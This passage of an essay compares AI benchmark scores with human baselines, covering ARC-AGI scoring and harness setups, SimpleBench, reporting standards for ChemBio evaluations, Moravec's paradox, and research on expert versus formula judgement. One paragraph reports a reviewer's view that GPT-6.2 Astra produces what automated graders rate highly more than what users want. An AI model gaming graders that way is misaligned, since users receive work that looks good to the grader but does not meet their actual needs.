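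The forecast for top performers already looks too late, at least for mathematics. When the lab made it, models could not yet match elite individuals, and FrontierMath was one of the two hardest benchmarks on the lab's scale. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, more than a year before the forecast date of October 2027. Epoch AI had noted that no mathematician can know the latest research in all the fields FrontierMath covers, so it is hard to imagine any individual matching that score.

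One benchmark can't establish Astra's place on the whole scale. But the date was always less certain than its published range of May 2027 to March 2028 suggests, because that range leaves out uncertainty about how capable top performers are. Their estimated position of 4.53 is based on only two scores, so the true position could be well above or below it.

### What to report with a human score

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In these tests, developers often treat matching human experts as a warning sign, so a misleading human score could affect how cautiously they release a model. The requirements for human baselines would suit almost any benchmark:

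- **The people.** How many took part, what their qualifications were and how the researchers recruited them.
- **The scores.** The average or another suitable statistic, with a measure of uncertainty and a reason for choosing it.
- **The test.** Any differences between the version that people took and the version that the model took.
- **The conditions.** How much time people had, which tools they could use, what motivated them to try hard and how long they typically spent on a question.

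If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another way to interpret the result. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons with earlier models, because each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last even as models become very dangerous in absolute terms.

They illustrate the requirements with an invented group of 15 experts who average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would be above the experts' average but inside the interval, so its developer couldn't confidently say it was better than the average expert. Without the interval, most readers would assume it was.

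In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model was ahead of experts on three of the six tests and roughly level with them on the other three.

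Even that comparison was flawed, as Reed and colleagues disclosed, because the experts had to identify every correct answer on a virology test, while Gemini had to pick only one. The single-answer version is easier and can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on it, but on the harder version o1 scored 35% and o3 44%.

Other researchers have asked for similar details. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards 10 points for stating a human score and 15 for also explaining how the researchers obtained it. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, describes its human teams by their medals and degrees. One team included two International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalists, and another consisted of five researchers with doctorates. If a model beats one team and loses to the other, readers know roughly what kind of mathematician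 it has beaten.

The MATH paper meets many of these requirements despite its tiny sample. It gives the number of people, the time limit, the ban on calculators and all six scores. Others leave out most of this information when they quote "40% for a doctoral student" or enter the figure in a database, so the details need to be reported with the number.

Anyone comparing AI with typical adults also needs to know whether the researchers pooled people's answers and whether they used the same people's answers to choose the questions. Reporting every individual's score would help most, because it shows how many people a model outscores. For example, a model that scored 72% on MATH would have outscored three of the six students. Someone who had seen only the two scores in the MATH paper's introduction would know only that the model fell between a doctoral student who disliked mathematics and one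 of the best young mathematicians in the world.

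## What ordinary people do well that exams leave out

Examiners leave out questions that everyone can answer, because those questions don't help them decide who should pass. IQ test publishers do much the same. The exams that AI developers have borrowed from schools and professions therefore test almost nothing that every adult can do, such as recognising a friend from behind, carrying a tray through a crowded room, or learning how a colleague files invoices by watching her do it twice.

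Typical adults do most of their daily tasks almost perfectly, and experts would do them hardly any better. This is a good reply to anyone who considers the typical adult a low bar for AI. Typical adults look unimpressive in the OECD's survey and on Wason's card task, but both test abilities on which people differ. For most daily tasks, it makes little difference which human we compare a machine with.

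### Moravec's paradox

Machines have often been worst at these tasks. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which few people can do in their heads, but they couldn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that it is easier to build a machine that reasons formally than one that sees and moves as well as a person. Erdil (2024) uses it in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* to predict which tasks machines will take over first.

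Moravec thought that older abilities are harder to copy because evolution has had longer to improve them. Erdil considers this incomplete. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information with one another far faster than people do. His own version of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100,000 gigabytes to describe. Evolution can't have specified the connections one by one, so it must have shaped the brain's general design and the way it learns.
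2. By the age of 30, a brain has done about as much computation as developers use to train a large AI model, or less, and has learned from far less data. Where people still do better, their brains must be using better methods.
3. We should expect the best methods where evolution had a long time to work and where doing better made a big difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Advanced reasoning is too recent, and communicating well was of little use while everyone else was bad at it.

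Erdil also explains why the paradox surprises people. We tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers surpass everyone else. Evolution has left little variation in the abilities it has shaped most, so we think of them as easy. Erdil thinks that controlling one's muscles is harder than speaking and that speaking is harder than chess, which is the reverse of how most people would rank them.

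So his rule of thumb is that the bigger the gap between the median person and the best people after the same amount of training, the sooner we should expect machines to do the task. He expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science to be among the first tasks automated, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated much later. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but they don't belong in this later group because their jobs don't require unusual dexterity.

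Erdil's prediction about mathematics has done well. In 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The rule works less well for Go. People differ enormously in Go ability, but programs beat the best player only slightly after image classifiers had matched a trained person. Comparing people after equal training is also hard, because everyone practises seeing from birth and few people practise Go. Erdil treats the rule as one signal among many.

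Physical tasks remain the clearest gap in the evidence about chatbots. The AGI Society's list of proposed tests for general intelligence includes one from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Almost any adult could find the kitchen, work out the coffee machine and look through the cupboards for mugs. A high score on a written exam is no evidence that a machine could do the same.

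### Three generations of puzzles

ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019, is the best-known attempt to test machines on something ordinary people can do. The puzzles use no words, numbers or specialist knowledge, and require only ideas that people pick up very early in life, such as that objects persist and that things can be inside other things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions.

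In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For instance, the first grid of each pair might show an empty green outline, and the second might show the same outline filled with yellow. People took about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but each puzzle combines several rules. For example, a small key in the corner might show that shapes with one hole turn red and shapes with two holes turn blue. The solver has to recognise the key, count the holes in each shape and recolour it. People took about five minutes per puzzle.

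ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the aim. In one game, tu93, the player must get through mazes while dealing with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

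### What "solvable by humans" means

The designers describe every version of ARC-AGI as fully solvable by people, but the evidence combines the results of more than one person. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, two people tried the first version's private puzzles. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the designers kept only those that at least two people solved.

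The designers used the same rule for ARC-AGI-3. They invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. 486 people tried 414 candidate games, with about ten people on each. The designers revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people finished, which guaranteed the human score of 100%.

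ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of their 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. In 15 of the games, most players failed to finish. All ten players completed the easiest game, but only two of 12 completed one of the hardest. The private games, which are used for models' official scores, are harder.

Some of these people could probably have done better. They had about 20 minutes per game, but half the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and $5 may not have been enough to keep a frustrated player going. Even so, a typical participant would have finished fewer than half of the games. Many people don't easily solve unfamiliar puzzles on a screen, which fits the OECD's finding that the typical adult is only at Level 2 in adaptive problem solving.

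The test also leaves out most of the skills Moravec's paradox is about. The designers made the images simple and gave players unlimited time for each move, to test reasoning instead of eyesight and reflexes. In one game, the ten players' results ranged from no levels completed to all six. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a spread that wide suggests machines will learn the task fairly soon.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

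Machines improved slowly on the first version of ARC-AGI. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was much faster. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%, and the 2026 winner 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

In December 2025 the company Poetiq scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described this as well beyond human level. That can be true only if "human level" means the level of one person rather than the panel, which had solved every puzzle.

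Some of the progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's usual numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it that numbering. The designers took this as a sign that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC puzzles. They made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones so that this kind of preparation would be less useful.

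When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. As The Decoder warned at the time, this wasn't on the same scale as the human 100%. Finishing a level isn't enough for a full score. If h is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and a is the number the model used, the model's score for that level is:

(h / a)²

Each level's score is capped so that an excellent result on one level can't make up for bad results on others. A model that needs 20 actions where the median person needed 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a player who matches the human median on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40% overall. Many of the San Francisco participants would have scored well below 100% on this scale.

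Models were still under 1% that spring. By the summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and the scores for later models depend heavily on the setup:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result in the standard setup, with 81.2%.

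The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The adapted setup uses the developer's software to carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that this difference mattered more than the model's reasoning effort setting. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum effort.

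ARC Prize reports both scores. It prefers the standard setup for comparing companies because every model works under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. The adapted setup seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the participants in San Francisco didn't forget what they had been thinking after each move. It isn't fair to compare scores from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard one.

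Astra also needed fewer actions than people did. In the adapted setup, it beat the human median on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer on the public games, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). Once a model had figured out how a game worked, it usually needed about as many actions as a person or fewer, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

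The human median includes only people who completed the level. On the last level of a game that two of 12 players finished, the median is based on those two alone. Comparing action counts therefore understates Astra's lead over a typical participant.

The action count leaves out the reasoning between moves, so fewer actions don't necessarily mean less effort. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

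A typical adult is no longer a demanding standard for this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with a focus on inventing new ideas. That will be harder to test with a panel of ordinary people, many of whom may rarely invent new ideas.

### Easy questions

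Other researchers have looked for questions that sound trivial. SimpleBench has just over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. A question in this style might state how many ice cubes someone drops into a hot frying pan each minute, then ask how many are still whole a few minutes later. It looks like an arithmetic problem, but the answer is none because the ice has melted.

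The human score on SimpleBench is 83.7%. In 2024, when the test was new, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% and people were far ahead of every model. The SimpleBench team later wrote on its website that people still outperformed the top model, Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%, but it has since struck out that claim. Tabbit, a company that collects benchmark results, lists a score of over 86% for Claude Fable 5.1 but marks it as unverified.

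So a model has very probably passed the human score, but that score is unreliable. It comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, chance alone could have moved the result by about five points in either direction, and the nine people may not be typical of others. The results don't clearly place Claude Fable, at 81.9%, below people or its successor above them. It is safer to say that the best models and this group are about level.

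Google DeepMind published a test with stricter scoring in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do and hide how often it gets easy things wrong. The test's 544 prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

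The top five models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues give credit for a family only if a model is consistently right across repeated tries and all versions, their average falls to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some cheaper models do far worse.

A fall of that size is roughly what we would expect from occasional slips. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four answers in a row right is:

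0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

The same arithmetic applies to people, who sometimes lose concentration or misread questions. Someone who gets 19 out of 20 easy questions right would get four in a row right only about 81% of the time, which is worse than the average of the top five models. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that most people can answer, but that doesn't mean the same person would answer them correctly every time. Their headline results include no human score under the strict rule, so we can't conclude that models are less consistent than a typical adult on these prompts.

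The choice of prompts also makes the models look worse. An original question was included only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong and reviewers agreed that a wrong answer would look absurd. The results are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't show how often a model fails at easy tasks in general. HellaSwag did the reverse, keeping the questions on which people did well.

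Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more time to reason helps much less with perception than with text and symbols. Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect this. Models still sometimes miscount mugs, even though within about six months of its launch they had almost completely solved a set of games that most players couldn't finish.

### Learning on the job

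A new employee usually isn't much use in her first week. She becomes useful by learning which supplier sends invoices late, what her manager means by "soon", and which official procedures people actually follow. Nearly everyone can learn this way to some extent, but exams rarely test it because it takes months.

In 2025, language models were very poor at retaining new information, as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory suggests. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can't carry what it works out in one conversation into the next unless other software saves it.

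In 2026, developers greatly improved models' performance by giving them better records of their earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score once it could keep its past reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

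*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns each game entirely through its own notes. It tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out, and any short programs worth reusing. The notes remain available when the model runs out of room for the full history. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using one graphics card and no internet connection, with a model that had not been trained on the test games.

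GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it write and run code. In the maze game tu93, it first wrote a program to find its way around. It added a second for combat when it met the guards, a third to predict the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. A good new employee also writes down what she has learned and corrects it when it proves wrong. The human players had no such tools, or even a notepad, so this run can't be compared directly with theirs.

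These are real examples of a system improving through experience without any change to its parameters, but they cover a small part of what a new employee does. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a player handles a game it hasn't seen before, so it can't show whether playing nineteen games helps with the twentieth. GPT-6.2 Astra also scores 30 points lower in the setup where it has to rely on the notes it chooses to keep. That is a concern because an assistant that works for the same company for a year will depend heavily on choosing the right things to write down.

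The games also give clearer feedback than most office jobs, since a player knows at once when she has completed a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that today's reasoning models do best in fields where answers can be checked exactly. Few offices offer such a check, so a new employee often has to guess from a raised eyebrow that her report was too long.

Models may be weak at this kind of guessing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble telling what the user wanted it to do. He adds that it is very good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user had in mind. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most other feedback was negative too. Astra was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players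 have to work out the goal of a game for themselves, so that ability evidently doesn't guarantee being able to work out what a person wants.

A more direct test would give an AI agent and a new employee the same month of work and compare how much each improved between the first week and the last. The agent already knows so much that it might well start out ahead, so the test would have to score improvement separately from the quality of the work.

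## How good professional judgement is

One argument for expecting AI to take over professional work is that professionals are easier to match than their reputations suggest. If two specialists often disagree about the same case, a machine doesn't have to be exceptional to do as well as either of them. Psychologists have tested professional judgement since the 1950s, mostly by comparing it with the results of simple arithmetic.

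### Experts against formulas

When a psychologist reads a patient's test results and decides in her head what they indicate, researchers call her conclusion a clinical prediction. A statistical prediction combines the same results by a fixed rule, such as adding three scores and subtracting two others. "Clinical" here covers predictions by any expert who relies on judgement, including a loan officer or a university admissions tutor.

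Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of experts and formulas in a 1954 book and found that the formulas generally predicted better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that about ten years later Meehl could still find only one example of experts predicting better, and that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed that example.

The largest later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies on a wide range of topics in health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6 to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. So experts usually don't do much worse than formulas, and they often match or beat them. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016),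 in *Noise*, would count the ties as wins for the formulas because formulas cost less to use.

### A judge with bad days

A formula has the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same case. Suppose an admissions tutor scores applicants out of 100, and by her own rule Ana deserves 70 and Ben 66. Tiredness or distraction makes each score either 6 points too high or 6 points too low, with equal chances. A quarter of the time Ana gets 64 and Ben gets 72, so the tutor picks Ben. A formula that applied her rule exactly would always pick Ana.

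Her rule isn't perfect either. Suppose that, in pairs like this, the applicant it favours turns out to be the better student 70% of the time. The formula is then right 70% of the time. The tutor is right when she follows a correct rule or departs from a mistaken one:

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

The formula contains only what the tutor already knows. It outperforms her by ten percentage points because her random errors turn good choices into bad ones more often than they turn bad choices into good ones.

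*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas that imitated their judgements. Each psychologist used 11 personality-test scores to judge how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then estimated how much weight each psychologist gave each score and built a formula from those weights. He didn't use the patients' real diagnoses to build the formulas, but 25 of the 29 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated.

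| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with the real diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula imitating a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' judgements | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula that adds three scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |

In this task, the psychologists' accuracy suffered more from having a poor rule than from applying it inconsistently, although people often cite this study as proof that inconsistency ruins expert judgement. Imitation raised the typical correlation by only 0.03, while weighting the scores better raised it from 0.31 to 0.44.

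The psychologists apparently also noticed some real patterns that the formulas imitating them left out, because adding up scores can't capture them. A typical psychologist's judgements correlated at 0.77 with the formula that imitated them. If everything else in those judgements had been random error, they would have correlated with the diagnosis at about 0.24 (0.31 × 0.77), but they correlated at 0.28. The psychologists' random errors still reduced their accuracy slightly more than the extra patterns increased it.

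### Adding things up

Dawes showed that a formula can do well even if nobody has worked out the best weights. He put all the inputs on a common scale and added them with equal weight.

For example, one applicant to graduate school has a test score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Suppose the standard deviation among applicants is 100 points for the test and 0.3 for grades. The first applicant is 0.7 standard deviations ahead on the test but about 1.3 behind on grades, so the equal-weight formula ranks the second higher.

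The table gives the correlation between predictions and results in four comparisons. The last column is for a formula with weights fitted to past results and then tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
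| Grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even formulas with random weights beat the average judge, as long as each input counted in the right direction. The exact weights matter less than one might expect because different weightings tend to rank people similarly. For example, if two inputs are unrelated, a total that counts the first one double still correlates at 0.80 with a total that counts the second one double.

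These results are weaker evidence about professionals than they look. The judges in the two middle rows were graduate students, and the admissions committee's 0.19 in the last row comes from only 23 students. In a more relevant study, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to try to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% correctly. Dividing each firm's assets by its liabilities classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better.

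### Two professionals and one case

In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) summarise the evidence from their book on "noise", their term for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 written cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than three and a half years on average.

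Forty-eight underwriters at an insurance company were asked in 2015 to set premiums for the same risks. Executives at the company expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55% of the pair's average. If two quotes averaged $10,000, one might be $7,250 and the other $12,750. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that the company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, typically differed by 43% on identical claims.

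Professionals also judge the same case differently on different occasions. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues cite a study in which software developers estimated on two different days how long the same task would take, and their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61.

Experience didn't seem to help. At two financial firms, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues found average disagreements of 48% and 60% among all the professionals they tested, and 46% and 62% among those with at least five years in the job. They suspect poor feedback is the reason. Expert chess players largely agree about who is winning because they have spent years finding out quickly when they were wrong, whereas an underwriter may never learn whether a premium was right. Kahneman suggested in an interview (Frueh 2022, *Try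 to design an approach to making a judgment*) that such people become confident simply because they start agreeing with their own past decisions.

If two quotes for the same risk are 55% apart, at least one must be far from the right price. The comparison doesn't show which one, or whether some underwriters are consistently good. The sentencing study used written summaries, so it doesn't show whether judges would agree more or less after hearing a real case. Kahneman and his co-authors think they would agree less, because real cases are more complicated.

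The economist Arnold Kling concludes in his review of the book for Econlib that computers will take over more of this work, since reducing noise means asking people to behave more like machines. But consistency is only useful if the rule is reasonable, and a court that sentenced every defendant to seven years, whatever the crime, would have no noise. Some machines are also less consistent than a formula. A language model, for example, can answer the same question differently on different tries.

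### Tetlock's forecasters

Disagreement alone can't show how often professionals are right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years checking forecasts by people whose work involved politics or economics. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts.

Most questions offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). The experts rated how likely each outcome was, and Tetlock compared their ratings with what happened. Someone who knew nothing could give each outcome a one-in-three chance.

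*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes how the average expert's predictions were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all the experts. Experts who drew on many sources and often said "however" did better than chance, while those who applied one big idea to everything did worse.

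The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have done very well. He also divided the possible answers into sensible ranges, which kept random guessers from making absurd predictions, such as growth of 40%.

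Caplan also points to the one major comparison with non-experts. Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, and worse than random guessing. Berkeley is a selective university, so these students were hardly typical adults. The study therefore doesn't show that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's, although the experts didn't know much more about the future than a simple rule could capture.

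Tetlock and colleagues add that the study measured how experts normally behave, not the best they could do. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so being wrong didn't hurt their reputations. In a later tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, his team trained volunteers, had some of them work in groups and combined their forecasts statistically. Of the best combined daily forecasts, 86.2% were on the right side of 50%. The top 2% of the team's forecasters became the first superforecasters, the group that AI systems have only recently matched on ForecastBench. These forecasters stayed ahead the following year, which suggests they hadn't just been lucky.

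### The spread within a profession

Judgement is only part of most jobs. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) estimated how widely output varies among people in the same job. The standard deviation was about 19% of average output in the simplest jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in the most complex ones. Output varied even more in sales jobs.

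If output follows a bell curve, a worker one standard deviation above the average in a complex job produces nearly three times as much as a worker one standard deviation below it (148 units for every 52). In the simplest jobs, the better worker produces about one and a half times as much (119 for every 81). "As good as a professional" is therefore a much vaguer standard than "as good as a packer", even among people with the same job title.

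These estimates describe the range among applicants. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, explain that people already in a job differ less, because employers turn some applicants away. They also estimate that the standard deviation in the dollar value of workers' output is at least 40% of the average salary. In a job that pays $100,000, someone one standard deviation above average would produce work worth at least $40,000 more a year than an average colleague's.

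In 2012 the management researchers Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined the output of more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a heavy-tailed distribution usually fitted it better than a bell curve. In such a distribution, a few stars produce a large share of the total and most people are below the average. Output would also have a long tail if it depended on several abilities multiplied together, as Shockley suggested.

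James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 that many of these measures would look lopsided however ability was distributed. For example, if we counted Oscar nominations, nearly every actor would score zero and a handful would score several, even if acting talent followed a bell curve. They found that measures covering the full range of results in a job, across a whole workforce, tended to be much closer to a bell curve.

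This criticism seems right for ordinary jobs, since nobody can process fifty times as many insurance claims as a colleague. The heavy tail is more plausible for science, where one person's discovery can be worth more than a department's routine work. A machine that matched the median scientist might therefore contribute little to the discoveries people care about most, even though one that matched the median claims handler could do much of a claims department's work.

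### What experts do before the formula starts

Someone has to choose a formula's inputs, and in these studies that was usually an expert. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) limits its claim to cases in which people have already coded the inputs and the result as numbers. A bank can code a firm's assets and liabilities this way more easily than a founder's evasive answer about why the accounts are late.

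In a study of Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did when a statistical formula combined them. The formula relied on the doctors to identify those features under the microscope, but the doctors were poor at combining them.

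Denver divided the work this way in the 1970s, when the city was arguing over whether its police should switch to a new type of bullet. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points. Adding up the ratings with equal weights identified a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to cause serious injury. The city council accepted it.

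Experts can also notice a rare fact that the formula omits. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, because he goes every week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict better. No reasonable formula for cinema visits would include broken legs, because they are too rare.

Kahneman accepted that a decisive fact like this should override a rule. But he thought people also give too much weight to details that aren't decisive, and become less accurate as they consider more of them. The research supports him to some extent, since people who could override a formula whenever they liked would in effect be making clinical predictions again. A loan officer should ignore the formula if he discovers that an applicant has forged accounts, but probably not if he just has a bad feeling about the applicant's handshake.

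### Doctors and AI on the same patients

Language models weaken the argument that experts are still needed to prepare the inputs, because a model can read a doctor's notes without anyone turning them into scores first. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested doctors and AI systems on step-by-step versions of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each doctor or system saw a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to name a diagnosis.

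Microsoft's system, which ran on OpenAI's o3, got 80% of the cases right, while 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20%. The system's tests and visits also cost about 20% less than the doctors'.

The doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. Banning searches was reasonable, since a doctor could have found the published answer. But these doctors were generalists, who would normally look up a baffling illness or refer the patient to a specialist. The journal also chooses such cases because they are hard, so a score of 20% is very weak evidence of how often doctors are right about ordinary patients.

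In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 American doctors, who could all use their normal reference sources. Doctors with only those sources had a median score of 74%, and those who could also use GPT-4 had 76%. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers wrote, scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

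The AI's lead was therefore 60 points in one study and 16 in the other. We can't attribute the whole difference to reference sources, because the cases, scoring and AI systems also differed. Still, GPT-4 beat doctors who could look things up, so the ban on doing so is unlikely to explain all of the Microsoft result. The trial also suggests that doctors don't automatically diagnose better when they're given an AI that outperforms them.

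Microsoft's system took over part of what Dawes had reserved for experts, since it chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. But doctors had already interviewed and examined the patients, and the system worked from what they had written down.

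## Whether professional work is easy to automate

Many office jobs require only modest reading and arithmetic, and AI systems are now better at both than most of the people who do those jobs. This suggests an argument that professional work is easier to automate than people assume:

1. Most workers read and calculate at a modest level in their jobs.
2. AI systems now read and calculate at a higher level than that.
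3. Therefore, AI systems could do much of those workers' jobs.

The OECD has made the clearest case for the two premises. In 2021 it asked experts whether computers could solve the literacy and numeracy tests in its Survey of Adult Skills. Their answers implied that AI could outscore 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy, according to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). The experts also expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026.

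The OECD added that large shares of the workforce use these skills every day at or below the computers' level. It concluded that AI could affect the parts of people's work that involve reading and numbers, which is a milder claim than the third line of the argument. It recommended that schools strengthen basic skills and teach students to work with AI.

### The forecast for 2026

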